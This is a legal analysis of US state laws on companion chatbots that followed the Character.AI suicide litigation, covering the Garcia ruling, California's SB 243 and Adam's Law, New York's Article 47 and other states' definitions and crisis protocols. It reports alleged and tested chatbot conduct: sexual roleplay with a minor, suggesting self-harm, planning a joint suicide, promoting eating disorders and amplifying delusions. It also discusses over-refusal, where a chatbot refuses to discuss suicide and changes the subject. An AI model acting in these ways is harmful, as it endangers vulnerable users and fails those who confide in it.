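# Statutory duties of care for companion chatbots after the Character.AI litigation

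## The Character.AI case and the turn to legislation

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with its user over many conversations. People use these systems as friends, confidants and romantic partners. Replika and Character.AI are well-known products built for this purpose, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT can also come to fill the same role. Since 2025, American states have passed laws that set out what the operator of a companion chatbot, meaning whoever makes it available to users, must do to protect them. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with such a law on 1 September 2026.

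Where no statute sets a duty of care, judges decide what an operator owes a lonely or suicidal user under the general law of negligence. Judges had barely begun to address the question when legislatures stepped in. The best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, produced one important early ruling before it settled.

### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers conversations with "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or figures the user invents, and at the time it was rated for ages twelve and up. The following is his mother's account, as Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised it in her May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Setzer talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of whom engaged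 him in romantic and sexual roleplay. Within a couple of months he was dependent on the app. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the chatbot attributed his troubles to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

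A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to establish that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. If the judge finds no duty, the claim fails, however careless the defendant may have been. Lawyers call a duty that judges recognise case by case a common-law duty of care.

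The common law does not generally oblige anyone to prevent a stranger's suicide, and courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain from someone else's negligence. The usual exception is a "special relationship", in which one party has taken charge of another, as when a hospital admits a psychiatric patient. In Florida the hospital's duty rests on the patient's confinement and on the staff's ability to supervise and restrain him. A chatbot's operator has no comparable control over a boy in his bedroom, although its servers process every word he types to the chatbot, which gives it more information about him than most strangers have.

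### What the court decided in May 2025

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the order contains no findings about what Character.AI did to Setzer.

Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, but argued that its control over an app allegedly aimed at minors was enough to create a duty. Conway answered that she had cited no authority for that. The negligence claim survived on a different ground. Under a 1992 decision of the Florida Supreme Court, *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a duty arises whenever someone's activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", provided that the defendant is in a position to control the risk. Garcia repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, citing Google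 employees' worries that users would read too much meaning into generated text. Conway reasoned that the defendants created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and so had a duty either to lessen it or to make sure that sufficient precautions protected others from it.

That basis for a duty is in a way broader than a special relationship, because it does not depend on anything particular between the company and one user. But it does not specify what the company must do. Conway did not need to decide whether a pop-up with a hotline number or an age check would have been enough, and a jury would have had to work that out afterwards.

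Garcia also sued under product liability, which in its strict form depends on whether a product was defective, not whether its maker was careless. The defendants replied that Character.AI is a service. Courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products (one refused to do so for the text of *Dungeons & Dragons*), but a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where the plaintiff claimed its design had distracted a driver. Conway, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, made the same distinction. She allowed the product claims so far as they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' programmed human mannerisms, and not from the ideas expressed in the conversations. The two will be hard to separate in practice because a feature such as a character's stutter is both a design choice and part of what the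 character says.

Garcia's claim of negligence per se also survived. Under that doctrine, breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence, or at least create a presumption of it. Florida had no statute on chatbots, so Garcia relied on one against lewd exhibitions to children over the internet. Conway let the claim through, remarking that neither side had offered more than conclusory statements on whether the statute applied. She also kept Google in the case, both as the alleged maker of a component and for allegedly aiding Character.AI. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and, as Garcia wished, the claims against Google's parent, Alphabet.

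The defendants' most ambitious argument was that the First Amendment barred the entire suit, because a chatbot's output is speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she did not accept that the output was speech merely because it resembles video game dialogue or social media posts, both of which courts protect. She wrote that the deciding factor is how it resembles them, and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to such a model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at this stage, though she did not hold that it is unprotected.

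The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called Conway's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway had expressly put off deciding whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output. The legal scholar Calvert (2026) argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that it does. If he is right, most negligence claims over what a chatbot wrote would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

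### The settlement

The parties agreed to settle before she could answer it. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) quotes a court filing of 7 January 2026 that disclosed a "mediated settlement in principle". The filings did not give the settlement amounts. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause.

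A settlement may well be the better result for the families, but it leaves the law about where it was. No jury decided whether the company had been careless or whether its carelessness caused a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning on duty. Other judges may find her order persuasive, but it does not bind them. Operators still dispute that they owe a duty. OpenAI has since asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

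Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). So litigation can badly hurt a company without producing a rule that other companies could follow.

### What a statute changes

A statutory duty is an obligation to protect others that a legislature has written into law. In *Garcia*, Conway's order would have left a jury to decide, after one boy's death, which precautions had been "sufficient". California's SB 243 of 2025 specifies one in advance. An operator may not let its companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for responding to those who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. A company can therefore comply before launch,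 and one that launches without a protocol is in breach from the first day, even if no one has been harmed. The rule also binds every operator the law covers, including small ones that no family has sued, whereas a verdict against Character Technologies would have bound only the parties to the case.

A list of precautions has the drawback of covering only what the legislators thought of, while a negligence duty extends to new facts. California kept both by making the duties in SB 243 cumulative, so an operator who meets every one of them still has whatever duties the common law imposes.

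Some critics warn both courts and legislatures against moving too fast. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability for AI presumes courts can foresee its full consequences, and that it could deter systems that do more good than harm. His objection has less force against a statute like SB 243, because operators know in advance what compliance requires. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) urges Congress to enact a general duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, backed by safety evaluations with published results. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for such harms or guard against them. Most of the states have preferred specific obligations to a general duty of care.

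### How SB 243 shrank

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia filed her suit. In his statement to the legislature, he referred to a teenager in Florida who ended his life after forming an attachment to a chatbot, and warned that "our laws are falling behind". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, reproduced at length press accounts of Garcia's complaint and of a Texas suit alleging that a chatbot had suggested self-harm to an autistic 17-year-old. The hearing took place six weeks before Conway's order, so California's legislators were responding to the families' allegations rather than to a court decision.

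California legislators weakened SB 243 considerably before passing it. The bill still contained its two most intrusive provisions in July, when the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) described it as filling a "regulatory gap", but both had been removed by the 4 September version. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the last analysis before the final vote, states that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill.

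| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement rewards | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use | No rule |
| Audits | Regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary | No rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Every user, at the start and every three hours | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours by default only for users the operator knows are minors |
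| Annual report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to a crisis service, and what protocols it has; from 1 July 2027 |

The cuts match what opponents had asked for. TechNet and other trade groups complained that audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models with little benefit to users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the ban on rewards restricted speech to adults as well as children and would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The industry did not get everything it wanted, because the bill still lets injured users sue. The bill also seems to have lost supporters. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had singled out the reward ban for praise, and the children's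 advocacy group Common Sense Media both supported the bill in July, but neither is on the list of supporters in the September analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

Some web summaries still present the deleted parts of the bill as law. For example, the machine-written summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) includes the rule on unpredictable rewards. The mistake is easy to make because even the September analysis reprints the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to a section that had already been removed. The reliable text is the one the governor approved, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), Chapter 677 of that year's statutes.

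### From New York to twelve states

New York enacted Article 47 of its General Business Law in May 2025, the month of Conway's order, and it took effect on 5 November 2025. California followed, although many sources call it the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and its main duties began on 1 January 2026. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* calls it the first state law to impose design, disclosure, safety and reporting requirements on companion chatbot platforms. A narrower version of that claim is defensible, because SB 243 has special rules for minors and Article 47, as Tobey and colleagues point out, does not.

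Newsom vetoed a second chatbot bill, AB 1064, on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had cleared the legislature on the same day as SB 243, according to Bloomberg Government's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025). It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message, Newsom supported the aim but wrote that restrictions this broad might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors' use of conversational AI. His concern is understandable because a language model's output is never fully predictable. An operator could hardly promise that its chatbot was incapable of a harmful reply, so the cautious course would be to exclude children altogether.

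Most of the other states that have legislated did so in 2026. By September, laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii. Nine more were due to take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

California and New York, the first two states to legislate, then passed further laws to protect children. On 10 September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. It revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed eleven months earlier. New York followed on 28 October 2026 with Article 48, which bans unsafe companion features for minors.

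## Which chatbots are covered, and what operators owe every user

The twelve laws define the product they regulate in different ways. Some define it by what a chatbot can do, some by how it behaves, and some by little more than whether it holds a conversation. Nearly all of these definitions cover a dedicated companion app, so the wording matters most for general assistants, tutors and game characters.

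### Capability, behaviour or conversation

California's SB 243, as enacted, covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, regardless of how the company markets it. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same wording but omits the phrase about social needs, so an operator there cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its product is incapable of meeting those needs.

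New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion under Article 47 as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because "and" joins the three criteria, a chatbot that meets only two of them falls outside the law. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). An operator might therefore avoid both laws by stopping its chatbot from asking, unprompted, how the user feels, even though the product could remain just as absorbing.

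Some websites confuse Article 47 with Assembly Bill A6767, a different and broader proposal. The two are easy to mix up because A6767, as posted on the New York State Senate site, would also have created an "Article 47" with sections numbered from 1700.

The definitions in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska do not require a relationship with the user. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* applies to publicly accessible software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", and the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of Colorado's act, has nearly identical wording. In the Iowa General Assembly's *S.F. 2417*, simulating conversation has to be the software's "primary purpose". Colorado's law starts on 1 January 2027 and Idaho's on 1 July. Iowa's also starts on 1 July,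 according to News From The States. A definition this wide would cover a bank's help desk chatbot, so the laws' scope depends heavily on their exclusions, of which Idaho has nine.

SB 243 excludes three kinds of product. The first is a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The second is a video-game bot that is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker, if it does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir the user's emotions.

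Washington narrowed the exclusion for customer-service bots. A bot loses the exemption if it sustains a relationship with customers and produces output likely to elicit an emotional response. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into companion territory. Oregon, by contrast, exempts smart speakers without conditions, so one with a devoted, flirtatious persona would be exempt there but covered in California.

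### Four products under the definitions

All three kinds of definition cover a role-play app such as Character.AI, though New York's and Oregon's apply only if its characters sometimes ask about the user's feelings unprompted.

ChatGPT is a harder case. SB 243 probably covers it, because it can hold a warm conversation and remember the user the following week, and people do not use it "only" for productivity or research. TechNet seems to have read the bill that way in 2025, when it complained about the cost of audits for general-purpose models. In New York, OpenAI could reply that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, and could invoke Article 47's exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. A plaintiff would point to ChatGPT's memory and to the questions it often asks at the end of its answers.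 A court would have to decide whether such questions go "beyond a direct response to a user prompt", as the definition requires. The broad definitions avoid that dispute, since ChatGPT simulates conversation and is open to the public.

A homework tutor that remembers its pupils gets four different answers. Oregon excludes software that operates solely for education. New York probably does not cover the tutor either, unless it also asks pupils how they are feeling. Washington exempts only narrowly tailored tools for school or instructional settings that serve specific curriculum goals and offer no "open-ended conversational companionship", which a chatty tutor on a child's phone may well fail. SB 243 has no exclusion for education, so there the outcome depends on whether the tutor is friendly enough to meet a pupil's social needs. (In Idaho, where the law exempts tools on "a narrow and discrete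 topic", an algebra tutor looks safer than one that helps with every subject.)

SB 243 does not cover a video-game character with a fixed script. It may cover one that runs on a language model, because the exclusion applies only if the character "cannot" discuss mental health or self-harm, and players are good at steering such characters away from the game. Oregon's version exempts game software only if the software "does not respond to input" on topics such as self-harm. Read literally, a studio would lose the exemption if its character answered a suicidal player with a hotline number. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a cautious studio might still program its characters not to respond.

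### Google and the exemption for embedded chatbots

Exclusions can spare products such as spreadsheet assistants from duties that few people think they need, such as maintaining a suicide protocol. The technology think tank ITIF recommends definitions with exclusions in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Idaho's exemption for a feature inside another application or website "that is not a conversational AI service" has drawn particular suspicion. If the quoted words describe the host application or website, as the grammar suggests, a chatbot built into a search engine or social network is exempt regardless of what it says to people.

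In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, and found that all except Georgia's exempted embedded chatbots. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on 18 March. Transformer inferred from the similar wording that someone had coordinated the bills. Google did not respond to its questions about the exemptions or Google's role in shaping the legislation. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Similar wording is weak evidence of who wrote the bills, since legislatures often copy one another. Google's support and its proposed changes in Hawaii are better documented,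 and it has an obvious interest in the exemption because it has chatbots inside its other products.

Some of the bills turned out differently than expected in March. Hawaii's is now the only one of the twelve laws without exceptions for business or narrow-purpose chatbots, as Tobey and colleagues point out. Nebraska's bill seemed likely to die in committee, but the Nebraska Legislature enacted a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act as part of *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), alongside a privacy law for farm data. In Colorado, a Senate committee adopted a narrower exemption on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) would have exempted an embedded feature only if its makers had not designed it to simulate emotional companionship and it was not part of a social media platform. The law would therefore still have covered a chatbot inside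 Instagram.

### Telling users that the chatbot is not human

All twelve laws contain a disclosure duty, but under SB 243's reasonable-person test, that duty may rarely apply to adults in California. Someone who downloads an app to talk to chatbots already knows they are talking to one, so the operator of a dedicated companion app can argue that it owes adult users no notice. Advocates quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) said the vague test invites disputes. In the same article, Tom Pickett, whose company Headspace runs a mental health chatbot, defended the law as a "reasonable balance". SB 243 does require operators to tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

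Oregon and Idaho have the same kind of reasonable-person test. Iowa uses the test too, and where it applies, the operator must show either a persistent disclaimer or one after every three hours of continuous use, according to the text in Biometric Update's *Iowa law puts labeling AI reminder requirements on conversational chatbots*.

New York requires notice whether or not anyone would be misled. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the operator must state, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the beginning of any interaction, though it need not be given more than once a day, and "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions". Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law does not define when one interaction ends and the next begins. If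 a user stops for forty minutes to eat, the operator has to decide whether the three hours start again. An operator that treated every pause as the end of an interaction could show only one notice in a day of heavy use.

Washington also requires notice at the start and at least every three hours, but without New York's once-a-day limit on the opening notice. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human or producing any output that conflicts with the notice. This goes further than any other state's rule for adults, and it is awkward for role-play. A *Game of Thrones* character who says he is a man of the north literally contradicts the notice. "Reasonable measures" probably gives operators enough room to treat fiction differently from a sincere question about whether the chatbot is human, but the statute does not specify this.

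Reminders cost operators almost nothing, and an official with a phone can check in an afternoon whether an app shows them. They may also help people who have lost track of what they are talking to. A presentation by WaTech (2025), Washington's state technology agency, described chatbots that mirror their users and "reinforce and amplify delusions". If someone has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious and in love with him, a message from outside the conversation could be a useful check on that belief.

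Most attached users probably do not hold the false belief that a notice corrects, since people can grow deeply attached to something they know to be a program. Repetition may also teach them to ignore the notice, much as they ignore cookie banners. A notice could even do harm if a lonely person reads, at his most distressed, that his only confidant is not real. Neither New York nor Washington lets an operator postpone a scheduled notice while a user is in crisis. New York leaves the wording open, though, so an operator could combine the notice with an offer of human help.

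Some states also restrict claims that a chatbot provides professional services. Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) prohibits operators from knowingly and intentionally programming a service to say that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. Colorado's act bars an operator from presenting its chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, which, according to Tobey and colleagues, include dietitians and attorneys.

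### The crisis protocol

Operators in California, New York, Oregon and Washington may not offer a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol, whether its users are adults or minors. All four laws require a referral to crisis services, but they differ on what comes before and after it.

| | California SB 243 | New York Article 47 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
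| Detecting a user at risk | No separate standard | "Reasonable efforts" | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable methods", covering eating disorders too |
| Referral | Crisis services, including a hotline or text line | The 988 crisis line, a text line or another crisis service | 988, with a link; a youth line is an alternative for users under 25 | Crisis resources, including a hotline or text line |
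| If the user remains in crisis | No rule | No rule | Further intervention, based on "clinical best practices and expertise" | No rule |
| What the protocol must keep the chatbot from saying | Suicide or self-harm content | No rule | Anything that encourages suicide or self-harm | Anything that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it |
| Publication | Protocol; yearly report to the state from 1 July 2027 | No rule | Protocol; yearly public report | Protocol and yearly number of referrals |

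It is unclear what happens when an operator has a protocol and it fails. California's SB 243 requires the operator to "maintain" a protocol, while Washington requires it to maintain and implement one. A Californian operator whose software missed a suicidal message could argue that it had maintained a protocol and that the law does not require perfect results. In New York, *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a protocol "to take reasonable efforts" at detection, which also leaves room for failures that occur despite those efforts.

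Detection is the difficult step, because people in crisis often speak indirectly and fictional characters often talk about death. A filter that reacts only to the word "suicide" will miss some users in danger, while a very sensitive one will show a hotline number to users who are only writing tragic fiction. None of the four statutes sets an acceptable number of misses or false alarms. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to this kind of vagueness in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* and asked for objective requirements on concrete product features and a narrow defence for operators who could demonstrate good-faith compliance. Washington's legislators kept "reasonable methods" and did not add the defence.

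Washington's law does include eating disorders, which the other three laws do not mention. The WaTech presentation had cited safety tests by Common Sense Media in which chatbots encouraged suicidal behaviour, planned a joint suicide and promoted eating disorders. Including eating disorders makes detection harder, since a conversation about dieting can look harmless for weeks. The required referral is also less suitable, because the only resource the law names is a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and someone with anorexia may need a different kind of help.

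Of the four states, only Oregon requires anything more if a user keeps talking about dying after the chatbot has given out the number. Operators there must use clinical best practices and expertise to establish how the chatbot provides "additional intervention". The statute does not specify the intervention, so it could be a more direct message, a pause in the role-play or a transfer to a person. But an operator that never consulted a clinician would find it hard to show that it had complied. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

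SB 243's limit on content is the broadest, and perhaps too broad. An operator's protocol must prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and the operator must report its protocols for prohibiting responses "about suicidal ideation or actions". An operator could comply most safely by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all. The chatbot would then give a user who had just confided in it a phone number and change the subject. The Oregon and Washington texts target encouragement (and, in Washington, instructions), so a chatbot there can continue the conversation and urge the user to call someone.

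### What the referral counts will show

From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report includes the referral count for the previous calendar year. The first reports can cover a full year because SB 243 was in force throughout 2026. Oregon's reports, due by 31 December each year, also cover the previous calendar year, so the first will cover 2026, before Oregon's duty to refer existed. Washington requires operators to publish their referral count on their website and in their app. In Colorado, operators report to the attorney general.

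SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but doesn't define them. Clinicians can measure suicidal ideation by asking patients set questions from tested questionnaires, but a chatbot operator usually has to interpret whatever a user types. The July 2025 version of the bill included a count of users' suicidal thoughts, which needed a sound method of measurement. The final law dropped that count, so the measurement requirement looks like a leftover.

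A count of referrals is not very informative by itself. It can rise because more users are in distress, because the software has become better at detecting distress, because it has started flagging song lyrics by mistake, or because the app has grown. The count also doesn't show whether anyone called the hotline. Responding to a lawsuit in March 2026, Google said that its Gemini chatbot had referred the user in the case to a crisis hotline multiple times, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). In an annual report, those referrals would look like evidence that the protocol was working.

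Tests by outsiders come closer to what regulators need, because the tester knows what the right response would have been. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* gave the group's lowest rating to AI Overview and AI Mode, which generate answers within Google's search engine. Both missed clear signs of suicidal ideation, validated purging and failed every severe-harm test. Such tests show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens to real users. They also expose a gap in the definitions. SB 243 probably does not cover AI Overview, which hardly sustains a relationship with its users, and in Idaho Google could claim the exemption for features inside other software. A teenager who types a suicidal thought into the search box may therefore get an answer from a system that the law does not require to have a crisis protocol.

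## Additional duties toward minors

SB 243 gives minors three extra protections, but only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. The operator must then disclose that the user is interacting with AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

The three duties apply only when an operator actually knows that a user is a minor; a well-founded suspicion is not enough. SB 243 does not require operators to ask for a birth date, so an operator can avoid all three duties by never asking, while a more careful competitor takes them on by doing so.

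Under the Oregon and Washington laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, operators can less easily avoid the duties toward minors by not knowing a user's age. Oregon's duties apply once the operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. A girl who asks for help with her eighth-grade homework has probably given the operator such a reason, although a court might have to decide whether a clue counts when only software has read it. Washington's rules apply if the operator knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". An app full of cartoon schoolchildren would meet the second test without proof of anyone's age, but a general assistant that is popular with teenagers probably would not.

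### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, who died in 2025. His family alleges that he killed himself because of his interactions with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which probably covers ChatGPT.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. The second option spares adults an age check, but the default limits on time and memory would stay on until the operator had actual knowledge that the user was an adult.

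Operators that determine age will mostly rely on a signal from the user's device. Under another Californian law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems must collect a user's age at account setup and pass apps an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). An operator that receives the signal counts as knowing the bracket, so it no longer benefits from not asking users their age. Where the signal cannot establish an age, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which is to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would accept methods such as facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. A teenager whose phone has the wrong birth date may therefore pass as an adult more easily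 in an app than in a browser.

An operator that identifies children and blocks them has to do little more than publicly describe its age checks. Adam's Law does not impose the ban on minors that Newsom feared AB 1064 would cause, but a company may still choose to exclude them to avoid the cost of compliance.

From 1 July 2027, the rest of the law applies to operators that admit children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, they must assess its risks to children, including physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The assessment must describe how they tested for these harms and, if they used only publicly available benchmarks, justify that choice. They must also take reasonable measures against the risks they find and publish a child safety policy.

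The crisis protocol for minors goes further than the one for all users. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would risk serious harm to the child), give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. An operator that provides the helpline connection need not contact a parent at that stage, although some press reports wrongly state that operators must always alert parents, and a legislative press release, California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, gives the same impression. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, however, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep relevant records for at least three years.

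Four default settings, which only a parent can change, limit how absorbing the product can be:

- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into later ones ("persistent conversational memory").
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- The child spends at most two hours a day on all of the operator's companion chatbots together.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17, who can resume a stored conversation as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. An operator with effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics, may also turn on memory for them by default.

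Operators must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of output. These outputs fall roughly into four groups, shown here beside the twelve features that New York's Article 48 bans.

| | Adam's Law: reasonable measures against | Article 48: banned features |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and health | Encouraging self-harm, drugs, alcohol, disordered eating or harm to others; attempting diagnosis or treatment, except as a regulated medical device; discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help |
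| Sex and romance | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child; depicting the child or others in it; expressing romantic interest | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |
| False closeness | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion; claiming a special understanding of the child; encouraging reliance for emotional support; excessive praise | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions; implying a personal, professional or authority relationship; personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery; unsolicited questions about emotions; using personal information from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours old; deceiving minors about being a machine; other simulated companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation |
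| Pressure and concealment | Discouraging breaks; soliciting purchases to maintain the relationship; advertising in chat that breaks the law's rules; encouraging a child to hide use or evade parental controls | Putting engagement above the safety guardrails |

A single flattering reply to a child does not automatically violate California's standard, because compliance depends on the operator's precautions. The law also expressly allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

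Operators may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child reveals in conversation to target advertising. They may, however, show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, rough location, device and any interest in a product the child expresses during the session. A child who mentions wanting running shoes could see an advertisement for them, but the operator could not add that interest to a profile.

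Adam's Law requires independent audits, which legislators had cut from SB 243. The first is due by 1 January 2029 or before an operator's first public release, whichever is later, and further audits are due every two years. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits, according to a California State Senate committee analysis. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Until 2032, the audit requirement does not apply to an operator whose gross revenue in the previous year was below $500 million. That threshold probably exempts most dedicated companion apps but covers the largest makers of general assistants.

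### A possible gap in early 2027

Adam's Law may leave Californian minors with less protection for six months. Its first section deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors and does not delay the deletion. Californian statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, and Eichen and Leong give 1 January 2027 as this law's effective date. The main replacements, including the break reminders and the measures against sexual content, do not begin until 1 July.

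The duty to determine age has no delayed effective date, so from January to June an operator would have to find out which users are children while owing them little more than it owes adults. It would still need a crisis protocol for all users and a notice for anyone who might mistake the chatbot for a human.

This interpretation rests on the statute's dates, and there seems to be no published commentary or later amendment on the point. A court might doubt that legislators meant to suspend protections in a child-safety law, but it would struggle to find another date in the text. The practical effect may be small, because operators have little reason to remove safeguards they must soon replace with stricter ones, and the common-law duty of care continues. Legislators could close the gap with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

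### New York's ban on companion features

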